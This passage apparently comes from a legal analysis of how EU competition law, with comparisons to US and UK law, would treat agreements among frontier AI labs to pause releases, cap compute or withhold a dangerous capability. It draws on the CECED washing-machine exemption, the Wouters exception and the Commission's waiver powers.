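The evaluator would see plans that the labs must hide from each other. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how an outsider can handle such material. METR, a non-profit evaluator, had extensive access and could publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold confidential details that it said rivals could use to move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

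This protects competition, but a test-based pause would rely more heavily on such a report, because rivals would have to stop work over a finding whose evidence they could not check. Publishing the test would help, since rivals could at least see what the failed model could not do, or could do too well.

According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the evaluators the company has promised to admit will come from several organisations. If the same people did this work at all four labs, they would know every lab's plans. Hua and Belfield accept third-party audits provided the auditor does not pass between competitors any information they may not exchange directly. Using a separate team for each lab would make that condition easier to meet.

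### Changing one feature at a time

#### Duration

Shortening the release delay from three months to two weeks would not change its classification, because the labs would still have agreed to delay release. Under the Irish beef case, a time limit alone is unlikely to remove an anticompetitive object. The same applies to shortening a compute cap from a year to six months.

However, the length of a pause can also count against the labs. If they added a six-month minimum to the amended test-based pause, a lab that repaired its model in three weeks would have to wait more than five additional months. The danger would no longer explain the restriction, and the agreement could become a restriction by object again.

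#### The trigger

Adding a trigger would help the release delay far more. If a lab had to hold back its flagship only when that model failed a published safety test, and could launch as soon as it passed, the agreement would be the same as the amended test-based pause and would probably not count as a restriction by object. The trigger has to be a danger in the model, because a delay that began whenever one of the four labs announced a launch would only protect the others from being late.

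The compute cap is harder to defend in this way. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that labs adopt "common limits" and commit not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. His main measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model can compress the information in text after the first stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's own figures in response. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it, including that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems.

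If the four labs replaced their cap with a contract along these lines, the condition for lifting the limit would relate to safety, which would improve their case. But the limit would still hold back every model that reached a certain general ability, whether or not it had a dangerous skill, so the agreement would probably still restrict competition by object.

Pachocki proposed that labs adopt the limits individually, which might keep them outside Article 101, though the word "common" raises some doubt. If several labs committed to the same number within a few weeks, a competition authority would want to know how they had arrived at it.

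#### Scope

Of the four agreements, the promise to withhold a capability is the most sensitive to changes in scope. If the labs extended it from autonomous intrusion to all advanced cybersecurity skills, they would withhold tools that many companies want for protecting themselves. If they extended it to advanced coding, they would withhold one of the main things customers pay for. The agreement would then be hard to distinguish from an ordinary limit on output, and the answer to whether it restricts competition by object would change.

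A narrower scope can also help. If the labs applied their three-month delay only to a model able to guide a novice through making a virus, most flagship models would stay on schedule. The delay would then resemble the withheld-capability agreement, but the labs would still have to explain why they held back the whole model when they could have blocked the dangerous skill.

The scope of the test-based pause depends on what "similar" means. If it means models with the same dangerous skill at the same level, one failed test might stop two products. If it means models of comparable size, one failed test could stop all frontier models, and the labs would have agreed to a general pause with an uncertain start date.

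#### Launch dates

Suppose the labs add a clause to the withheld-capability agreement under which each privately tells the others when it will launch its next model. They do not need this information to keep intrusion tools from the public. Hua and Belfield list information exchanges that reduce uncertainty about a competitor's behaviour among the restrictions by object, and *Banco BPN* has since confirmed that such an exchange can be a restriction by object without a wider cartel. The new clause would probably be one too, even though the rest of the agreement was not.

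Some proposals for safety cooperation come close to this. In what Hua and Belfield call a "heads-up", a lab tells its competitors about a forthcoming release so that they can point out reasons to delay it. Hua and Belfield advise labs to share only what the purpose requires and to give recipients no power to restrict or delay the release. A test-based pause would go against that advice if rivals could vote on whether a model had passed.

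Public information about past models is less risky. Pachocki, quoted by Mowshowitz, acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Customers and regulators can see the same figures, which contain no launch date. But Hua and Belfield note that even historic data can be sensitive if it reveals something about a company's future, and a rival can extrapolate from the figures.

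#### Outsiders

Exempting smaller developers from the release delay or the compute cap does not make either agreement more harmful to competition, because those developers can operate as before and their customers can still buy from them.

The assessment changes if the four labs gain power over other developers. If they persuaded the large cloud companies to rent computing power only to developers whose models had passed the test, and then refused to let newcomers take it, the test-based pause would become a barrier to entry. Even the amended version would then probably be a restriction by object under *Super League*. Open access to the test, clear criteria and an evaluator that the four labs did not control would answer much of this objection.

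Hua and Belfield considered a similar arrangement, in which an industry body formally approves each release in advance. They feared influential companies might skew the rules against a rival or a new entrant, and thought an authority would probably treat such abuse as part of an agreement to exclude competitors.

#### Prices

A term on prices would make any of the four agreements a restriction by object, at least as regards that term. Felstead gives two examples that labs might find tempting. Two labs could agree on a minimum price for their safest models, or several could promise not to undercut each other so that they could all afford safety research. That promise has a respectable purpose, but the Bulgarian lawyers' minimum fees in *Em akaunt* also had one and were still a restriction by object.

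A price floor could put a test-based pause in the same agreement at legal risk, because it would give an authority a reason to suspect that the pause was also meant to protect revenue.

### What has changed since Hua and Belfield wrote

Hua and Belfield examined fourteen forms of cooperation between AI companies and found that labs could make most of them reasonably safe with modest changes. Much of their advice fits the four agreements. They prefer voluntary guidance to binding rules and independent third parties to direct exchanges, and they are wary of any norm that keeps a product from the public. They do not distinguish between withholding a whole product and withholding one capability, so they might well be more pessimistic about the intrusion agreement.

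Their article appeared in spring 2021, a few months before the Commission's *Car Emissions* decision. That decision strengthens the case against the compute cap, because the Commission treated a limit on technical development as a restriction by object even though the companies had not agreed on prices or quantities.

The article also predates *Super League*, *Em akaunt*, *Tondela* and *ROGON*, which have changed the importance of the *Wouters* exception. Hua and Belfield mention *Wouters* in a footnote as another way to fall outside Article 101(1), and remark that the agreement in that case had a public-law character. Since then the Court has ruled that the exception does not apply to restrictions by object, but has made clear that it can apply to agreements between companies. The exception is now almost certainly unavailable for the release delay, but more promising for the withheld capability,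 provided that agreement is not a restriction by object.

During the pandemic, the Commission published a framework that allowed companies to cooperate more closely to supply scarce essential products. Hua and Belfield thought this might lead to a more flexible approach to cooperation in AI, for example under Article 101(3). The Court has since held in *Tondela* that even a pandemic does not in itself justify an exception to Article 101(1). It did not rule out more flexibility under Article 101(3), but labs cannot rely on an emergency to avoid a finding that their agreement restricts competition by object.

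To reduce the risk from OpenAI's Assist Clause, Hua and Belfield also recommended in 2021 that labs start cooperating early, with enough of them joining to ease the pressure to race and others staying outside to preserve competition. This makes sense for joint research, where an authority usually examines the effects on competition. It would not protect the release delay, because an authority that finds a restriction by object does not have to measure how much competition remains.

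### Felstead's ranking under US law

Felstead's 2025 paper ranks pauses by how firmly the labs commit, with voluntary pausing as the safest private design, a formal agreement as the riskiest, and separate contracts with a shared auditor in between. The European test would probably separate the four agreements differently. Felstead treats coordinated agreements to delay releases and to limit capabilities alike as possible output restrictions, which US courts ordinarily condemn without examining their effects. The agreement to withhold a capability would therefore start in the same group as the release delay, but in the EU its narrow scope could take it out of that group.

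He sees two possible ways for labs to avoid automatic condemnation in the US. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a case about college sport, the Supreme Court accepted that judges may decline to condemn an arrangement automatically where they have little experience of it, or where the product can exist only if competitors restrain themselves. The European counterparts are *Budapest Bank* on experience and *Tondela* on sport. The necessity argument is weak in both systems because labs can build and sell models without restraining each other.

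Felstead thinks a shared auditor might help labs make such a case, if the auditor is independent and its evaluations are objective and involve no discretion. Those qualities would help in the EU too. Separate contracts would help much less, since a European authority could still find that the labs coordinated through the auditor.

A US statute already treats joint research more leniently but expressly excludes agreements that restrict output. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) suggests that Congress permit such restrictions where labs can demonstrate a link to reducing risk, under a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. Congress could limit this to specific triggers, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability. The amended test-based pause could qualify if it had a time limit and a review, but the three-month release delay would not, because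 no danger triggers it.

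## What each classification leaves open to the labs

The maximum penalty is the same whether an agreement restricts competition by object or by effect. Labs whose agreement is classified as a restriction by object can still win the case if it qualifies for an exemption under Article 101(3). The European Commission once granted this exemption to most of Europe's washing-machine makers, who had agreed to stop making their least efficient models.

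### Fines, nullity and damages

Under Regulation 1/2003, which governs the enforcement of Article 101, the Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover in the previous business year. The ceiling normally depends on the whole corporate group's turnover, so Google DeepMind's would depend on that of its parent, Alphabet. The Commission can also order the labs to end the pause, which might worry them more than a fine if they sincerely fear an accident.

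A prohibited agreement is void, but if the other clauses can be separated from the prohibited ones, only the prohibited ones are void. A promise between labs to stop training could therefore be void while a promise in the same contract to share safety tests remains binding.

Anyone who suffers a loss because of the agreement can claim damages. In *Otis* (2019), a lift-cartel case, the Court of Justice allowed claims even from people who neither bought nor sold in the affected market. A cloud company that lost training contracts during a pause might try such a claim. Claimants recover their actual loss with interest, not the triple damages that the plaintiffs in California want. National courts presume that a cartel caused harm unless the defendants prove otherwise, but claimants still have to show how much they lost. A subscriber who paid €20 a month and received a better model three months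 late would have to show how much less the older model was worth than the €60 paid over those months.

### The washing-machine agreement

The EU's energy label ranked washing machines from A, the most efficient, to G. In September 1997, the members of CECED, the European association of household appliance makers, agreed to stop making or importing machines in classes E, F and G after 1997, and most of those in class D after 1999. The signatories had about 90% of the market, and more than 95% once others joined. Classes D to G made up 10% to 11% of all machines sold in 1997, but more than a third of some major manufacturers' machines.

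In its *Decisión de la Comisión de 24 de enero de 1999* (2000, Spanish text), the European Commission found that the agreement restricted competition by object. The companies had competed across the whole range of energy classes. Those that already made efficient machines now knew that the other signatories would not offer inefficient ones, and buyers had fewer machines to choose from. The Commission reached this conclusion even though the agreement did not directly reduce output, since the makers would replace the old models with better ones.

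The Commission then exempted the agreement until the end of 2001. The year in the decision's title is probably a mistake for 2000, because the text cites a regulation from June 1999 and Agence Europe's *Commission authorises agreement between European producers and importers of washing machines* (2000) reported the exemption as news in February 2000. According to European Sources Online, the Commission later closed its examination of similar agreements on dishwashers and water heaters after concluding that the energy savings and environmental benefits outweighed the restrictions.

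CECED therefore shows that a restriction by object can qualify for an exemption even when almost the whole industry takes part. AI labs would have to meet the same four conditions.

### The exemption applied to a pause

#### Whether an avoided catastrophe is a benefit

Article 101(3) covers improvements in production or distribution and technical or economic progress, but does not mention safety. In CECED the European Commission treated lower pollution as an economic gain, because the new machines would wash the same clothes while polluting less. It valued each tonne of avoided carbon dioxide at €41 to €61, and put the benefits to society at more than seven times the machines' extra purchase cost. Avoiding an AI accident also spares society a cost, so there is no obvious reason to exclude it. Under the Commission's 2004 guidelines, however, other public goals count only if they fit the exemption's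 four conditions. Labs would therefore have to present safety as an economic benefit and support that claim with evidence.

That evidence would be hard to produce. CECED could estimate that the agreement would save 7.5 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2015, compared with the 38 that washing machines in the EU had used in 1995. Labs have no comparable way to estimate how much a pause reduces the risk of an accident. Suppose a pause costs European customers €5 billion in delayed benefits, and an accident would cost them €1 trillion. If the pause makes the accident 0.1 percentage points less likely, the expected benefit is €1 billion, less than the pause costs. It would break even at 0.5 percentage points, but experts could easily disagree about the size of the reduction by more than that.

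A pause might also only postpone the accident, so the labs would need to show that they would use the time to find and fix the danger, as in an evaluation-triggered pause.

The argument that the washing-machine agreement promoted technical progress was also simpler than the labs' argument would be. The Commission expected efficiency to improve as much in four years under the agreement as it would have in eight at the earlier pace, and thought the agreement would direct research towards machines better than class A. A pause slows the labs' main line of research, so they would have to show that it speeds up safety research enough to compensate.

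#### Whether customers get a fair share

Buyers of the more efficient washing machines paid more at first but recovered the difference through lower electricity bills within 9 to 40 months. The machines lasted 12 years on average. The European Commission added that the benefits to society would have given users a fair share even if individual buyers had gained nothing.

Labs would rely heavily on that remark, because a customer who waits for a better model gets no such saving. But the Commission did not need the remark to decide the case and has since become stricter. Under its 2023 guidelines, benefits to society can count only if the people who receive them substantially overlap with the customers in the affected market, and the part that reaches those customers makes up for the harm they suffer.

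The overlap between AI users and the people a pause or release limit would protect may be large. An engineered virus would threaten people who use chatbots as well as those who don't, and many people use the labs' models through other companies' products. But the labs could not count the benefit to people outside the market, including future generations. If a danger would mainly harm people elsewhere in the world, this could exclude most of the benefit.

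The Court of Justice made this condition harder to meet in sport. Wolters Kluwer's *EU Court of Justice Delineates the Scope of the Wouters Exception* points out that in *Super League* the defendants had to show a positive impact on each category of users, from professional clubs and young players to television viewers. Labs might similarly have to show a positive impact on subscribers, free users and software companies that build on the models. A start-up whose survival depended on the next model might gain very little from a pause.

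#### Whether the labs need the restriction

In CECED the Commission considered three milder alternatives. Information campaigns would not have been enough, because buyers do not take the cost of pollution into account. The EU's ecolabel rewarded the best machines but did not remove the worst from the market. An industry-wide target for average efficiency would have left each maker more freedom, but large retailers could have concentrated their orders on the inefficient machines.

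The reasoning about retailers supports the labs' main argument that a lab which slows down alone will lose customers to those that carry on. The Commission accepted a similar concern about buyers with bargaining power. In its 2023 guidelines, it also recognised that companies may need to cooperate on sustainability because the first to act would be at a disadvantage.

The labs' case is weaker where EU or national law already requires what they want to achieve. Under the same guidelines, an agreement is then generally not indispensable unless companies need to cooperate to reach the goal more cheaply. Labs would therefore have to identify a danger that their duties under the AI Act do not address, and explain why a joint pause would address it better than enforcing the Act.

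Each term must also be necessary. The washing-machine makers could choose how to reach the minimum standard, and the agreement did not restrict other features of their machines. An independent notary collected their sales figures and gave competitors only the totals. EESC (2004), a record from the EU's Economic and Social Committee, names PricewaterhouseCoopers in that role. Labs could use the same arrangement for sales or computing figures, but a test-based pause also requires someone to disclose which model has failed.

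#### How much competition would remain

The washing-machine makers still competed on price, brand and technical features. The main retailers thought these could influence buyers more than energy efficiency did. The technology for classes A to C was available to every manufacturer, and companies outside the agreement could keep selling less efficient machines.

During a joint pause, the leading labs could still compete on price and on products built with existing models. They would stop competing over the next model, which matters more to many customers than energy efficiency did to buyers of washing machines. Outsiders could still train new models, but they might lack the money and chips to replace the leaders.

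In the sustainability section of its 2023 guidelines, the Commission accepts that companies may eliminate competition for a limited time if this does not affect how competition develops afterwards. A three-month pause that left the labs' relative positions unchanged might meet that requirement, but a year-long cap that let trailing labs catch up, or gave the leading lab time to sign long contracts with customers, probably would not.

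#### Which agreements could qualify

The promise to withhold network-intrusion tools is the hypothetical agreement most like CECED. It removes harmful products and leaves the labs to compete on the rest, so it could qualify for exemption under Article 101(3) even if a court unexpectedly classified it as a restriction by object. The release delay with no trigger would probably not qualify, because the labs could test their models without agreeing on launch dates. A test-based pause could qualify if the test reliably identified a serious danger, but the labs would struggle to justify delaying a safe model while a rival repaired its own.

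### When the agreement is not a restriction by object

If a pause is not classified as a restriction by object, an authority must prove its effects on competition. That may not be difficult if the largest labs delay all their new models, because the authority could use the labs' own plans to show what customers would otherwise have received. Proving effects would be much harder if the labs promised to withhold one dangerous capability, since few lawful customers would notice its absence.

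If the authority succeeds and the labs invoke the Wouters exception, they have to show that it covers companies like them. In *Super League*, the Court of Justice described the exception as applying to rules that an association, such as a professional or sporting body, adopts to pursue ethical or principled objectives. A Wolters Kluwer post argued that this wording could limit the exception to private, quasi-legislative rules imposed on members of a profession, and exclude agreements such as sustainability standards. The post supported that limit because courts judging a profession's rules have to weigh regulatory objectives that do not fit easily into a cost-benefit analysis. On this reading, the exception would not cover a contract between four labs, even if they had good reasons for signing it.

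The argument has weakened somewhat since the post appeared, because *ROGON* opened the exception to agreements between undertakings. But the Court did not decide whether rivals with no regulatory role can rely on it to restrain each other. The labs' aim could help them, because the European Commission accepted only non-economic objectives under *Wouters* in its decision on the skating federation, and preventing a catastrophe fits that description better than protecting revenue does.

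Labs whose agreement fails under Wouters can still seek an exemption under Article 101(3), but their prospects depend on why it failed. According to the post, an agreement that fails because it goes further than necessary will fail the exemption on the same ground. If the court refuses to apply Wouters only because the labs are not a rule-making body, they can still argue that the pause was indispensable and that customers benefited from it.

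### How much the label costs

Classifying an agreement as a restriction by object matters less than the debate suggests, at least for the broadest and narrowest agreements. An authority could probably prove the anticompetitive effects of a general pause among the leading labs anyway, and the labs would have difficulty showing that the pause was proportionate under Wouters. A narrow agreement to withhold a dangerous capability will probably not be classified as a restriction by object.

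The "by object" label matters most for agreements between those extremes, such as an evaluation-triggered pause that also stops similar models. The pause's effects on the market might be uncertain, and a court might find it proportionate to the danger. If it were labelled a restriction by object, the labs could not rely on either point to escape Article 101(1), and would have to show under Article 101(3) that their own customers are adequately compensated. A pause that protects a billion people but compensates the labs' customers too little could pass the Wouters test and still not qualify for the exemption.

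The classification also affects what the labs do before any case begins. Companies have to assess their own agreements, and lawyers will be slow to approve one that an authority can condemn without studying the market, so even labs with a good argument for an exemption may decide not to sign.

### Conduct required by law

A law that required the pause could spare the labs this uncertainty. In *Commission and France v Ladbroke Racing* (1997), a case about French companies with an exclusive statutory right to run off-course betting on horse races, the Court of Justice held that the competition rules cover only what companies do on their own initiative. Companies are not responsible for a restriction that the law itself imposes, but if the law still allows some competition, they are responsible for any agreement that prevents it.

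A national law would not fully protect the labs. In *Consorzio Industrie Fiammiferi* (2003), a case about Italian match producers, the Court held that a competition authority must disapply a national law that requires companies to breach Article 101. The companies cannot be punished for obeying the law before the authority's decision becomes final, but they can be if they continue afterward. A law that simply told labs to agree among themselves on a common pace would be open to this challenge, while one in which public officials set the limits would be much safer.

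The AI Act does not require labs to pause together. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, comes closer to requiring a stop, but only by individual developers. Under its safety and security chapter, each signatory decides in advance which systemic risks it considers acceptable and proceeds with a model only if the risks stay within those limits. Otherwise it must take measures such as restricting or withdrawing the model. Signing is voluntary, and a lab does not have to stop because a rival's model has exceeded the rival's limits.

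The Act also lets the Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the Commission imposed the same restriction on four labs, the effect could be close to that of a joint release limit. Article 101 would not apply to the conduct the Commission required, because each lab would be obeying an order. The labs would still have to avoid agreeing to go further than the orders did.

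### Whether Brussels can grant a waiver

Constantin reported in September that Europe has no waiver to grant because Brussels abolished individual exemptions in 2004. This is true of the kind of clearance the washing-machine makers received. Under the old system, companies notified the Commission of their agreement and asked for an exemption. Since Regulation 1/2003 took effect on 1 May 2004, an agreement that meets the conditions of Article 101(3) is lawful without a prior decision, and companies judge for themselves whether theirs does.

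The old procedure would have been too slow for most AI pauses. CECED notified its agreement in October 1997, and the Commission took more than two years to exempt it, though the exemption applied from the date of notification.

The Commission can still give labs some assurance by declaring, under Article 10 of Regulation 1/2003, that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement because the agreement either falls outside the prohibition or qualifies for the exemption. National authorities and courts may not contradict such a decision, so it would give labs almost everything they want from a waiver. But the Commission can adopt one only on its own initiative and only where the EU's public interest requires it. Labs can suggest a decision but have no right to one, and the Commission adopted none in the regulation's first two decades.

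Informal guidance is more realistic. Under a notice revised in 2022, companies can ask the Commission for a letter on a novel or unresolved question if an answer would be useful beyond their own case. In July 2025 the Commission issued two letters, one about port operators buying electric equipment together and the other about carmakers negotiating patent licences as a group. A joint pause is novel, but the Commission does not answer hypothetical questions, so the labs would have to present a concrete plan. A favourable letter would not bind national authorities or courts. It would mainly protect the labs from fines by the Commission, provided they had described the agreement accurately and the facts did not change.

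The guidelines contain both a soft safe harbour for sustainability standards and the general conditions for technical standards that a binding pause fails. Constantin therefore also goes too far in writing that the only soft safe harbour for competitors' standards since 2004 covers sustainability. The sustainability safe harbour would hardly help the labs either. Even if AI safety counted as sustainability, a standard qualifies only if it causes no significant rise in price or fall in quality, or if its participants have no more than 20% of any affected market. Customers would get older models for as long as the pause lasted, and the leading labs would exceed the 20% limit.

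#### The reform of Regulation 1/2003

The Commission is revising the regulation, but the plans it has described would not bring back waivers. The European Commission (2025) opened the consultation in July of that year with two aims, to improve its own procedures and to address fragmented enforcement. CMS lists five areas for reform:

- investigative powers, including remote inspections and summoning people for interviews;
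- faster decisions, through changes to the rules on interim measures;
- access to the Commission's files;
- the role of complainants and other third parties;
- inconsistent enforcement at national level.

Noerr's *Reform of Regulation 1/2003* (2026) reports that 73 companies, law firms, associations and others responded. Its summary of their views covers information requests, inspections and the rights of the defence, but does not mention individual exemptions. Easier interim measures could even leave labs worse off, because the Commission might suspend a pause sooner, as the Portuguese authority did with the football clubs' agreement.

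Any change to the rules is also some way off, so labs that want to pause sooner have to work with the present ones. MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025) reported that the Commission planned to publish its proposal in the third quarter of 2026, with agreement among member states to follow from 2027.

### The position in the UK

The UK's Chapter I prohibition, in the Competition Act 1998, has almost the same wording as Article 101(1), and the Act provides an exemption with the same four conditions. UK courts do not have to follow *Super League* or *Tondela*. Section 60A of the Act requires them to avoid inconsistency with what the Court of Justice had decided by the end of 2020, but they may depart from those earlier rulings for listed reasons, including a later judgment of that Court. The Irish beef judgment therefore still counts against a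 joint pause in the UK. However, labs there have a better argument that *Wouters* can still apply to restrictions by object, because the Court expressly ruled this out only in 2023, after its more lenient wording of 2017. A UK court could still adopt the 2023 rule if it found the reasoning persuasive. The UK authority's 2023 guidance on the exemption lets companies count benefits to all UK consumers when they cooperate against climate change, but does not extend that treatment to AI safety.
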